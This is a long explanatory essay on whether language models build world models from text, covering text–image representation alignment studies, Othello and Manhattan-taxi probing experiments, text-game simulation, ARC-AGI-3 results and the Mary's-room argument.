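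You can also use distances to identify places. Suppose an aerial photograph shows three settlements without names. Since the three distances between them all differ, you can work out which settlement is which. You couldn't if the towns were all 4 km apart. So if a pattern of distances is irregular enough, and you have a second map to compare it with, you can work out which points correspond.

A person who has never seen colour but has read a lot about it is in a similar position. She knows that orange lies between red and yellow, and that purple is closer to blue than to yellow. She can answer many questions about which colours are alike, but she has no second map, and she can't learn from the pattern what red looks like. The comparison is imperfect because a town's position is itself a relation to the grid of the map, so further measurements can establish it. Philosophers disagree about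 whether the look of red also consists of relations, and the example doesn't settle the question.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how well a small set of words matched between two models can locate other words. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They looked for a single rotation (reflections allowed) that would line up 1,446 of these directions in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, with those in Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. "Dog" and "elephant" were not among the 1,446. When they rotated the difference between the directions for those two words into the image model and added it to the activity for a photograph of a dog, the model answered that the picture showed an elephant.

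Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers trained without text. A rotation fitted on fewer than 600 category names raised the score of categories left out of the fitting above almost all others. So the text-only model's arrangement of ordinary objects matches, at least roughly, one learned from pixels. But the researchers supplied the pairs of matching words. People had also chosen the classifiers' thousand categories, so even the networks without text had learned to divide up the world as people do.

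### Language as a lossy code

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains what gets lost between {z^k} and m by treating language as a code with a shared codebook. A codebook is a table that the sender and receiver both have, so the sender only has to send the number of an entry. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The word is enough because the listener already has an entry for cars. The code is lossy, which means the receiver cannot rebuild the original exactly. The listener pictures a car, but not the one the speaker had in mind.

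On this account, text contains the entry numbers and the relations among entries, while the contents of the entries stay in people's heads. That agrees with Taniguchi and colleagues' claim that a model recovers the geometry but not the particular states. It also makes the word "collective" problematic, because people can mean different things by the same word. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their meaning. A model trained on everyone's text must blend these meanings or learn which writers use which. Xie and Alanwar also cite work that found less conceptual variety in models than in human populations, and the least in models post-trained on human preferences.

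Speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second, while one estimate for the human eye is around ten million bits per second. Both figures are rough. The gap doesn't mean that language loses almost everything that matters, because much of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, and a writer can spend a page on one glance. But writers still have to choose what to record, and their choices follow patterns.

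### What people don't write down

People seldom state what they expect their readers to know already. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports that the word "murdered" occurs far more often than "exhaled" in a huge body of web text, although everyone exhales thousands of times a day and very few people are ever murdered. Reporting bias is this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. A learner that judged how often things happen by how often they appear in text would get a badly distorted picture.

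Writing contains evidence of obvious facts even when people rarely state them. Few people write that you have to be inside a house before you can leave it, but almost every story about someone leaving a house is consistent with it. Children's books and safety leaflets also spell out what other texts assume. A network that has to predict whole passages can learn a good deal from such evidence. It is most likely to miss facts that are common in experience, seldom described and not implied by much else, as may be true of the fact that a dark glass cooktop can still be hot.

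Skills are a harder case, because people often can't write them down even when they try. Michael Polanyi's example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, in a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean and the speed. Most cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it isn't enough to keep anyone upright. A language model can state the rule and explain the physics, but riding takes muscle control and a sense of when to use it. Similarly, a surgeon who turns a patient's leg to find where it stops can write "internal rotation limited to 15 degrees", but her note doesn't convey how the joint felt, which is how she knew to stop there.

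Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, report a result that seems to point the other way. They trained a small network to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a simulated room laid out as a grid. The network started with no knowledge of the words and learned by imitating a program that could do every task. They then compared how the network and several language models arranged the 108 possible instructions. A similarity score based on each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours was 0.70 to 0.73 for models such as Llama, compared with about 0.14 expected by chance. However, each instruction combines one of six verb phrases, one of six colours and one of three objects, so instructions that share words are likely to end up close together in almost any system. Even a perfect score would show only that the language models group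 the instructions as the trained network does, not that they could navigate the room.

How much fine sensory detail gets into writing depends on the language. Xie and Alanwar describe a comparison of 20 languages and five senses in which smell was the hardest sense to put into words in most languages. English speakers usually describe a smell by naming a source, as in "it smells like bananas". Speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen general words for odours and name smells as consistently as colours. So some of what seems impossible to put into words is only hard to express in the languages that make up most training data.

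Some things are hard to record in writing even when the vocabulary exists. In a replication across 22 laboratories, people who described a face 20 minutes after seeing it were 16 percentage points less likely to pick it out of a line-up afterwards than people who did not describe it. The experiment is about memory rather than text, but it suggests that a verbal description and a remembered face contain different information, because a description that held everything in the memory should have done no harm. A transcript of speech also leaves out most of the tone a listener uses to judge whether "I'm fine" is true.

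The Jahai example also raises the question of who writes. In Taniguchi and colleagues' mathematics, each sentence is a sample that depends on the experience of everyone in the society. Actual text depends mostly on the experience of people who write, and someone who posts every day contributes thousands of samples. UNESCO counts more than 700 million adults who cannot read or write. Small children, people too ill to type and people who work all day with their hands also write little. Other people write about them, but the text then records mostly the observer's experience. In the hip study, for example, the models read what doctors had noted about patients' pain. More transcription would not capture the feel of a joint, but this gap, unlike the others, has a fairly clear remedy, because people can record and transcribe what the missing speakers say.

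### Do text and images lead to the same structure?

Researchers can test the collective world model hypothesis by comparing a network trained only on text with one trained only on images. If writing carries the relational structure of what people have observed, the two networks should arrange the same things in similar ways.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) had already made the stronger claim that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this comparison, text and images are both shadows, and larger networks better represent the reality behind them. One reason the paper gives is that few representations work well for many tasks, so the more tasks networks master, the more likely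 they are to develop similar representations.

Huh and colleagues treat text and images as projections of the world. Taniguchi and colleagues treat text as a projection of what people have perceived, largely with their eyes, so they also expect text models to resemble image models. Since both accounts predict this resemblance, finding it would not show which one is right. People also decide what to photograph, so image collections have a reporting bias too, and some of the resemblance may arise because people choose similar things to write about and photograph.

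The usual test is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take four photographs with captions, showing a husky in snow, a wolf, a poodle and a sledge. An image model turns each photograph into a vector and a language model does the same with each caption. For every item, find the closest other item according to each model:

| Item | Closest photograph | Closest caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Sledge | No |
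| Wolf | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Poodle | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Sledge | Husky | Husky | Yes |

The models agree on three items out of four, so the score is 0.75. In general, researchers look at the k closest items instead of one. If N_image(i) and N_text(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of item i, the item's score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common,

s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

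and the overall score is the average over all items. A score of 1 means identical neighbours everywhere. With n items, chance gives about k/n when n is large.

The invented example also shows that two models can agree on a match because no better one is available, which is a weakness of the score. Both models matched the poodle with the husky, but the only other candidates were a wolf and a sledge.

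Huh and colleagues used the score on photographs and captions from Wikipedia, with k = 10. They found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of image models. They also acknowledged that representations learned from different senses may never become identical, even in principle, because different senses deliver different information. Touch, for example, can give you the shape of an object but not its colour.

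Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, noticed that this evidence rested on only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. With that many pairs, the image model and language model they tested scored 0.135 at k = 10, meaning the two models shared, on average, a little more than one of their ten nearest neighbours. When the researchers enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. With so many candidates, each model finds much closer neighbours, but the two models find different kinds. For a photograph of a car, the image model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make of car, whatever angle it was photographed from.

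Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools, so a large pool does not make every score collapse. The score for text against images also held steady when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the data and stayed at one hundredth of the items. With 15 million items, that means 150,000 neighbours, so the score measures only broad agreement. The original test did the same, because its 10 neighbours out of 1,024 items were also about one hundredth.

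*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) had reached a different conclusion after correcting the scores for what unrelated networks would produce. Most signs of global similarity disappeared, but agreement about local neighbourhoods remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the items, so they were hardly local.

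Koepke and colleagues then asked whether the captions were too short. They had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for a set of photographs sorted into categories. Agreement between text and image models rose with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then leveled off. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between two image models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences between pictures, but only 51–58% on a measure that compares the ranking of all the distances between pictures. They conclude that text and image models represent the world similarly at a coarse level but organize the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world.

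The evidence supports that conclusion well for the broad picture, but some doubt remains because a language model wrote the captions. The 500-word captions may have repeated the same kind of detail instead of adding what a careful human observer would notice.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that better captions improve the match. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, the best score on Wikipedia's short, untidy captions was 0.143. Scores passed 0.3 on two sets of photographs that people had captioned carefully. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

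| Comparison | Items | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image models, Wikipedia captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 |
| Text and image models, web images (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 10 | 0.008 |
| Text and image models, Wikipedia captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 10 | 0.143 |
| Text and image models, careful captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 10 | above 0.3 |
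| Two models of the same kind (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 10 | about 0.5 |

The two teams disagree about whether language models still become more like image models as they get stronger. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend had levelled off for recent models when they measured strength by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues found the trend again when they used the most detailed captions, with models' scores on a broad knowledge test correlating with their agreement with an image model at r = 0.66. Shortening those captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so the captions' accuracy and relevance to the picture seem to matter, not their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement with the image model. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists when captions are clean and informative,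 but that text and image models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

Herbst and colleagues have the better evidence on the trend, because poor captions could easily hide it. Their scores don't address Koepke and colleagues' point about fine detail, since 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is again the coarse setting. Testing both points would take millions of photographs with careful human captions, and nobody has yet reported such a test.

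In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) averaged a language model's vectors for several captions of the same photograph. Each added caption, up to about ten, made the average a better match for the image model's vector. Averaging gave no benefit when they shuffled the captions among the photographs. Several descriptions of one scene together therefore seem to carry more of its structure than any one of them does, which fits the idea of a *collective* model particularly well. However, people had written only the first five captions for each photograph and the rest were machine paraphrases, so part of the gain probably came from averaging out quirks of wording. They also found that turning the photographs grey hardly affected the match, while removing the objects from them weakened it considerably.

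Even perfect agreement between networks would not settle what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection, which is the same problem as with the frog's nerve cell. An image model and a language model might both place the husky beside the wolf because both track snow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data come to resemble each other, but rejects the Platonic reading as unmotivated, partly because it is unclear what the networks are supposed to be converging on. Reality is not a representation, so a representation can't turn into it. The comparisons also leave out the first link of Taniguchi and colleagues' chain, because they compare networks only with each other and don't measure z^k, the states of the people whose experience the text is supposed to encode.

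The difference between coarse and fine structure can matter in practice. If what holds for things in photographs also holds for hips, a model trained on reports and a model trained on scans would largely agree about which hips are arthritic, but would often disagree about which two patients are most alike. A surgeon who decides by recalling her most similar earlier patient relies on judging how alike patients are.

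## What counts as a world model, and whether language models have one

A representation counts as a world model only if the system uses it. A network trained on hospital reports may arrange patients internally much as a network trained on scans does, but that similarity wouldn't show that either network uses the arrangement when it recommends an operation.

People who disagree about whether language models have world models often set different requirements. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that standard, a weather model qualifies even though it leaves out most details of the atmosphere. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) requires an explicit record of the current state and a rule for how actions change it, so a network could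 meet Zhu's definition without meeting this one.

Three standards of increasing strength help to keep the evidence apart. A taxi driver who knows her city illustrates them:

- **Use.** Something in her head is arranged like the streets, and it guides her turns. For a network, the evidence is an intervention on such an arrangement after which the behaviour changes as it would if the world had changed.
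- **Coherence.** Everything she knows about the streets fits on one map. A network meets this standard if it treats all histories that end in the same situation alike and tells different situations apart, across the whole domain.
- **Simulation.** She can work out what would happen if a bridge closed, or whether yesterday's other route would have been faster. The evidence here is a prediction, many steps long, about actions nobody has taken yet, which holds when someone takes them.

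A system can simulate a familiar district of a city well even if its model of the rest is incoherent, but it needs a coherent model to simulate the whole city well.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which depend on the whole game so far.

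Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a "word", and the training data included no information that C4 lies next to C5, or that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the same network before training. Memorizing whole games can't explain this, because when the researchers retrained the network without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

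They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes had errors above 20% at every layer, but probes with one extra layer got the error down to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the low error must come mostly from what the network learned in training rather than from the probe using its extra layer to work out the board itself.

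The linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to identify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, and that a linear probe can read this distinction well. To see why colour is harder to read, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then c = m × t. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can read m directly but can't multiply m by t to get the colour.

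Li and colleagues altered the network's internal board to test whether the network used it. In a given position, they adjusted the internal activity until the probe read a different state for one chosen square. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored the old board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

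Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions after the change averaged 0.12 errors when scored against the altered board, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the change. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network couldn't have seen those boards in training, so it must have been computing legal moves from the board state the researchers had written in.

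This meets the standard of use about as clearly as any experiment has, but the world is tiny and the network had learned nothing else. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the learned features were very similar across models.

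### Places and dates in a language model

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in ordinary language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave models, mainly from the Llama 2 family, news headlines and the names of cities, landmarks, historical figures and artworks. Linear probes could read approximate latitudes and longitudes from the activity that place names produced, and approximate dates from the activity for people and events, even for names the probes had not been trained on. The probes worked much better for places around the world than for places within New York City, so these maps too were better at a coarse scale.

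A map that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the model writes. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that correspondences of this kind are easy to find. If the nerve cells in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, then with enough cells, some pattern in their colours would match the layout of the furniture in her house. The pattern would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to the colour of nerve cells.

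Williams therefore requires two things before a correspondence counts as representation. Later processing in the model must be sensitive to the corresponding internal relations, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations match the relevant part of the world. What counts as success depends on what training selected for.

Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that provides some evidence of sensitivity. A model answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", its output tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism explains at best part of how the model answers these questions.

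The other requirement is harder to test because the structure of text resembles that of the world. A model might place "Warsaw" in the right relation to "Poland" because it tracks which city is each country's capital, or because it tracks which words people write together. These relations differ for Australia, whose capital is Canberra but which people probably mention more often with Sydney. Williams proposes shifting a model's internal arrangement towards the true capitals in one trial and towards the cities most often mentioned with each country in another, then comparing how much each change improves performance.

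Nobody has yet reported the full comparison, but Williams cites a study that did half of it. When Chen and colleagues shifted two small models' activity for a city name away from the city's true coordinates, the models got much worse at naming its country. Shifting it closer helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the models used something like a map, but weaker evidence that the map was of the Earth rather than of how people write about it.

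### Do the pieces fit on one map?

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) examined how an Othello network keeps its board up to date. It found that the network uses many narrow rules, each covering a particular part of the board, rather than the general rule for flipping discs that the researchers thought it might have learned. For example, one rule might be that if a disc has just landed on A4 and the squares beside it are occupied, those squares now belong to the player who placed it. The network got the right board by combining many of these rules.

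This result concerns how the network calculates the board. Critics often cite it as evidence against world models, but many local rules can together form a consistent model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for that consistency.

They first show that the usual test, checking whether the predicted next step is legal, is too easy. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. Only long stretches of play reveal that the program isn't tracking the board.

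Now take a taxi in a grid of streets. "North, east" and "east, north" end at the same corner. If the taxi is going to the same destination in both cases, everything that matters about its situation is the same, so exactly the same continuations should be possible. Write L(s) for the set of continuations a network accepts after the history s, meaning those in which it gives every step at least a 1% probability. If histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same situation, coherence requires

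L(s₁) = L(s₂)

Suppose that "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner, but the network accepts "west" only after the first. Its answers then imply that the corner both has and lacks a street going west, which no map can show. Vafa and colleagues score such a pair 0, and a pair without any disagreement 1. They also run the test in reverse, checking whether the network identifies the continuations that distinguish two different situations.

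They trained networks from scratch on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes and did impressively by ordinary measures. Given a new start and destination, it produced the shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity in 91% of cases. Another network learned from random routes through the city.

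| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Same continuations after two histories with the same end | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of real differences between situations that it detects | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 0.08 | 1.00 |

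In the detour test, software occasionally replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, and the network had to continue from there. A driver with a map would have little trouble with a single detour. When each turn had just a 1% chance of being replaced, the network trained on shortest routes failed to reach the destination by legal streets in almost a third of cases.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted each network's routes. Even the map for the network trained on random routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Scattered errors don't explain this, because when the researchers took correct routes and added errors at the same rate as that network's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

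A network trained on shortest routes may represent a street but still give it less than a 1% probability because no sensible route uses it, which would lower the network's score for detecting differences. This can't explain the score of 0.10, because the sensible continuations from a given corner to a given destination don't depend on how the taxi reached that corner. It can't explain the detour results either.

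The same pattern appeared in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed the tests and the one trained on championship games failed them. Varied experience may explain both results, but the experiments can't separate its effect from those of data quantity and network size. The random data were far more plentiful in both domains (91 million routes against 2.9 million, and 20 million games against about 110,000), and the better taxi network was about 17 times larger. If the heuristics found in Othello networks are typical of the one that passed, the experiments do show that a network built from local rules can be coherent.

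Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to repair the taxi network by training it to predict up to eight steps ahead and to bring its internal forecast of each future state closer to the state it later reached. A probe could then read the current intersection in 96.7% of cases, up from 92.6%. But the network's internal map stayed fragmentary, with the coherence score rising only from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid routes under 1% detours from 69.2% to 73.3%.

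These networks were trained only on directions. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using puzzles about three people and three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" implies the same seating arrangement as "Bob is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3", so a coherent solver must accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, yet its coherence score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a model can solve a problem perfectly without treating equivalent descriptions of it alike.

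### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa and other colleagues asked a related question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be next month, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides.

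The researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had organized its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law of gravity, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this. But the forces it produced were inaccurate, and the best-fitting formulas the researchers found for them were complicated, looked nothing like Newton's, and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

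This arguably tested whether the network had the world model that physicists prefer. Orbits follow from a few geometric quantities, and a network that tracked those could have a fully coherent model of where planets go without representing force. The finding matters because people want to use such networks on new problems, and this network's way of predicting orbits didn't carry over to a new problem. A language model, by contrast, has read Newton's law in thousands of textbooks. It can state the law, apply it to an apple and write a program that simulates orbits because people worked out the law and wrote it down.

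### Running the world forward

Text adventures are convenient for testing simulation. The player types "open the drawer", and the game responds with "You see a key." In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate the game. Given everything so far and the player's next action, the model had to predict the game's reply and whether the player had completed the task. A prediction usually counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

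The researchers compared models given only instructions, or instructions and three examples, with much smaller models they trained on tens of thousands of recorded games, using five environments. The last column of the table covers longer runs, in which an agent plays a whole game in the model's simulation of the environment. The researchers replay the agent's actions in the real environment and divide their success rate by the rate the agent achieves when it plays there directly. A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the simulation work about as well as plans made in the real environment.

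| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Ratio for whole games (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (school science) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
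| StableToolBench (calls to other software) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The TextWorld results understate the models' accuracy, because the same scene can be described in different words. The untrained Claude model predicted what would happen in a household or a laboratory fairly well from general knowledge and a few examples, and a seven-billion-parameter model became nearly perfect after training. In ALFWorld, the trained models also handled new layouts and room types, so they hadn't just memorized particular houses.

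Simulation was least reliable in open-ended worlds such as a shop, where no model can guess which products a search will return. GPT-4o bought the right item in 29.4% of attempts in the real WebShop, but only 16.5% of the purchases it planned in an imagined shop worked when the researchers replayed them in the real one. Almost all of that loss disappeared when they started the imagined shop from real search results, because the model could work out what would follow from a page of products once it was given one.

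The trained models also predicted less well when weaker agents behaved in unfamiliar ways, since most of their training data came from GPT-4o's games. In one SciWorld comparison, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the model was trained only on GPT-4o's games and 0.81 when it was trained on the same number of games by four different agents. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only about one real game in eight, so the exact ratios are imprecise, but the direction fits the taxi results. A model's picture of the world is least reliable in situations that competent people or agents rarely get into.

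The imagined shop was also somewhat useful in practice. Buying something in WebShop ends the game, so agents can't undo a mistaken purchase. When agents could try out a purchase in the model up to twice before making it, GPT-5's success rate rose from 51.0% to 53.3% and GPT-4o's from 29.4% to 32.4%. All seven agents improved, but most gained less when allowed up to 50 trials than when allowed only a few, and GPT-5 gained only half a point with the higher limit. Li, Wang and colleagues think that repeated checking led the agents into unusual situations that the model predicted badly.

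These experiments test whether a model can predict what would happen next if an agent did something. They don't quite test whether it can tell what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which also requires keeping the hidden facts fixed. For example, if a player finds the left drawer empty and asks whether the key was in the right one, the model has to answer about the same house, with the key wherever it actually was. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the player couldn't see, but a model advising a surgeon has no such description of the patient.

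### What success in an unfamiliar world adds

Millière and Buckner distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability the task is meant to reveal. They cite a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table. It would perform flawlessly but have no competence beyond the table. Language models differ from this machine because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But they can still score well on problems because they saw similar ones in training.

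ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments designed to remove that advantage. Players aren't told the rules and have to work them out by acting and seeing what changes. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to its report *ARC-AGI-3* as revised in April. In July the Foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for that model on the Foundation's Standard harness, the result the Foundation treats as comparable across companies.

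A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model's weights were the same in both cases. How well such a system can use a world therefore seems to depend in large part on how it keeps track of what it has found out. Its "world model" may lie partly in a record of earlier moves and partly in the network that reads that record.

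Success of this kind is strong evidence of a usable model. A system can't look up rules that nobody has written down, and it is very unlikely to win repeatedly without tracking what its actions do. This is stronger evidence than the taxi routes provide, because there the network performed very well as long as nothing interrupted the routines it had learned.

We can learn much less from the scores about the form of the model. A system could succeed by keeping something like a picture of the board, by writing guesses about the rules in its chain of thought and testing them, or by combining many narrow rules, as the Othello networks did. These methods would produce the same score but might fail in quite different situations. A system can also win with an incomplete model, as long as the gaps only affect situations it doesn't meet on the way to winning. To find the gaps, someone has to force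 the system into those situations, as Vafa and colleagues did with their detours.

### Whether agents need a separate world model

Alaswad and colleagues argue that text prediction is the wrong training for this job. Training on text rewards probable words, and nothing in it requires a consistent record of the situation that the words describe. Planning needs such a record, s, and a rule for how an action a changes it:

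sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

They accept that language models sometimes develop both, but expect both to be fragile and to fail in long tasks because no part of the training enforces them. A separate world model, trained to predict states rather than words, would have both by design and could detect its errors by comparing the state it predicted with the one it observed.

Their evidence comes from a game called FLUX, whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and used reinforcement learning to train agents in it. Those agents won about 79% of games, while language models that read the rules and played through text won about 11%. The language models often made invalid moves or lost track of the game's state.

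The comparison is uneven because the agents had practised the game, while the language models had only read about it. It also offers evidence for both sides, because the simulator came entirely from a description in words, which must therefore have contained everything an accurate model of the game required. A language model that can write and run programs could in principle build such a simulator and consult it while playing. It would then be unclear whether to call the world model separate from the language model.

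Zhu's reply is more fundamental. Take any record of what someone did and what came of it, with history h, action a and outcome o. The probability of the whole record factors into two parts:

P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

The first factor describes what people tend to do in a situation, and the second describes what tends to happen when they do it. A network that learns to predict "she pulled the drawer, and it stuck" is learning a little of both, so a single network trained on one kind of prediction can contain a world model without a separate part for it. The trained models in *From Word to World* support this, since they learned to simulate a household by predicting text.

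Alaswad and colleagues also argue that small errors compound. If each step is right with probability p, then n steps in a row are right with probability pⁿ. At WebShop's 79% accuracy, ten steps would all be right less than 10% of the time. Yet plans made in the imagined shop kept about two thirds of their value on average, so many of the errors evidently didn't matter to the task, and an agent needs less than an exact match.

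These replies don't answer another part of their case, that watching what follows an action isn't the same as knowing what the action causes. Suppose surgeons operate mainly on the worst hips. Hospital records may show more pain a year later among patients who had surgery, even if the operation helped every one of them, and a network that predicts the records well will learn that pattern. The second factor in Zhu's equation describes what happens to the people who had the operation, which can differ from what would happen to this patient if she had it. Interaction helps, because an agent that chooses its own actions can see what they change, but we can't let an agent practise on patients as it practises on drawers.

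A separate world model doesn't avoid this problem. Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that one trained only on passive records can learn the same false causes. A model that learns from text, separate or not, also can't recover what the text leaves out. Two patients whose notes both read "groin pain on sitting" may have quite different hips and very different amounts of pain.

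## Knowing about senses and feelings without having them

A surgeon who reads "groin pain on sitting" may never have had a bad hip, but she knows from other pains how an ache differs from a sting. A language model has only read about aches and stings. How much this matters for its advice depends on what knowledge of pain it lacks.

Part of that knowledge is facts about the experience, for example that the ache starts after an hour in a chair and makes people give up long drives. Another part is how experiences compare, for example that a hip ache is more like a toothache than a burn. People can write down both, though they often don't. Someone who has had the ache also knows what it is like, but philosophers disagree about whether what it is like is a further fact.

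### What Mary learns

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and a black-and-white television she has learned everything that physical science could say about colour vision, including which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, what they do to the eye and brain, and why people then say "red". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson's argument runs as follows:

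1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a new fact, namely what seeing red is like.
3. Therefore some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Jackson later gave up the argument, and most of its critics reject the second premise. They agree that something changes for Mary but deny that she learns a new fact.

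David Lewis argued in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that when Mary first sees red, she gains the abilities to recognize it by sight, imagine it and remember it. This is much like learning to ride a bicycle, which gives someone a skill without teaching them any new physics. One objection is that a person can know what an experience is like without having all these abilities. Someone looking at an unusual shade of red knows what it is like while she looks at it, but a minute later she may be unable to imagine that exact shade or pick it out from similar ones.

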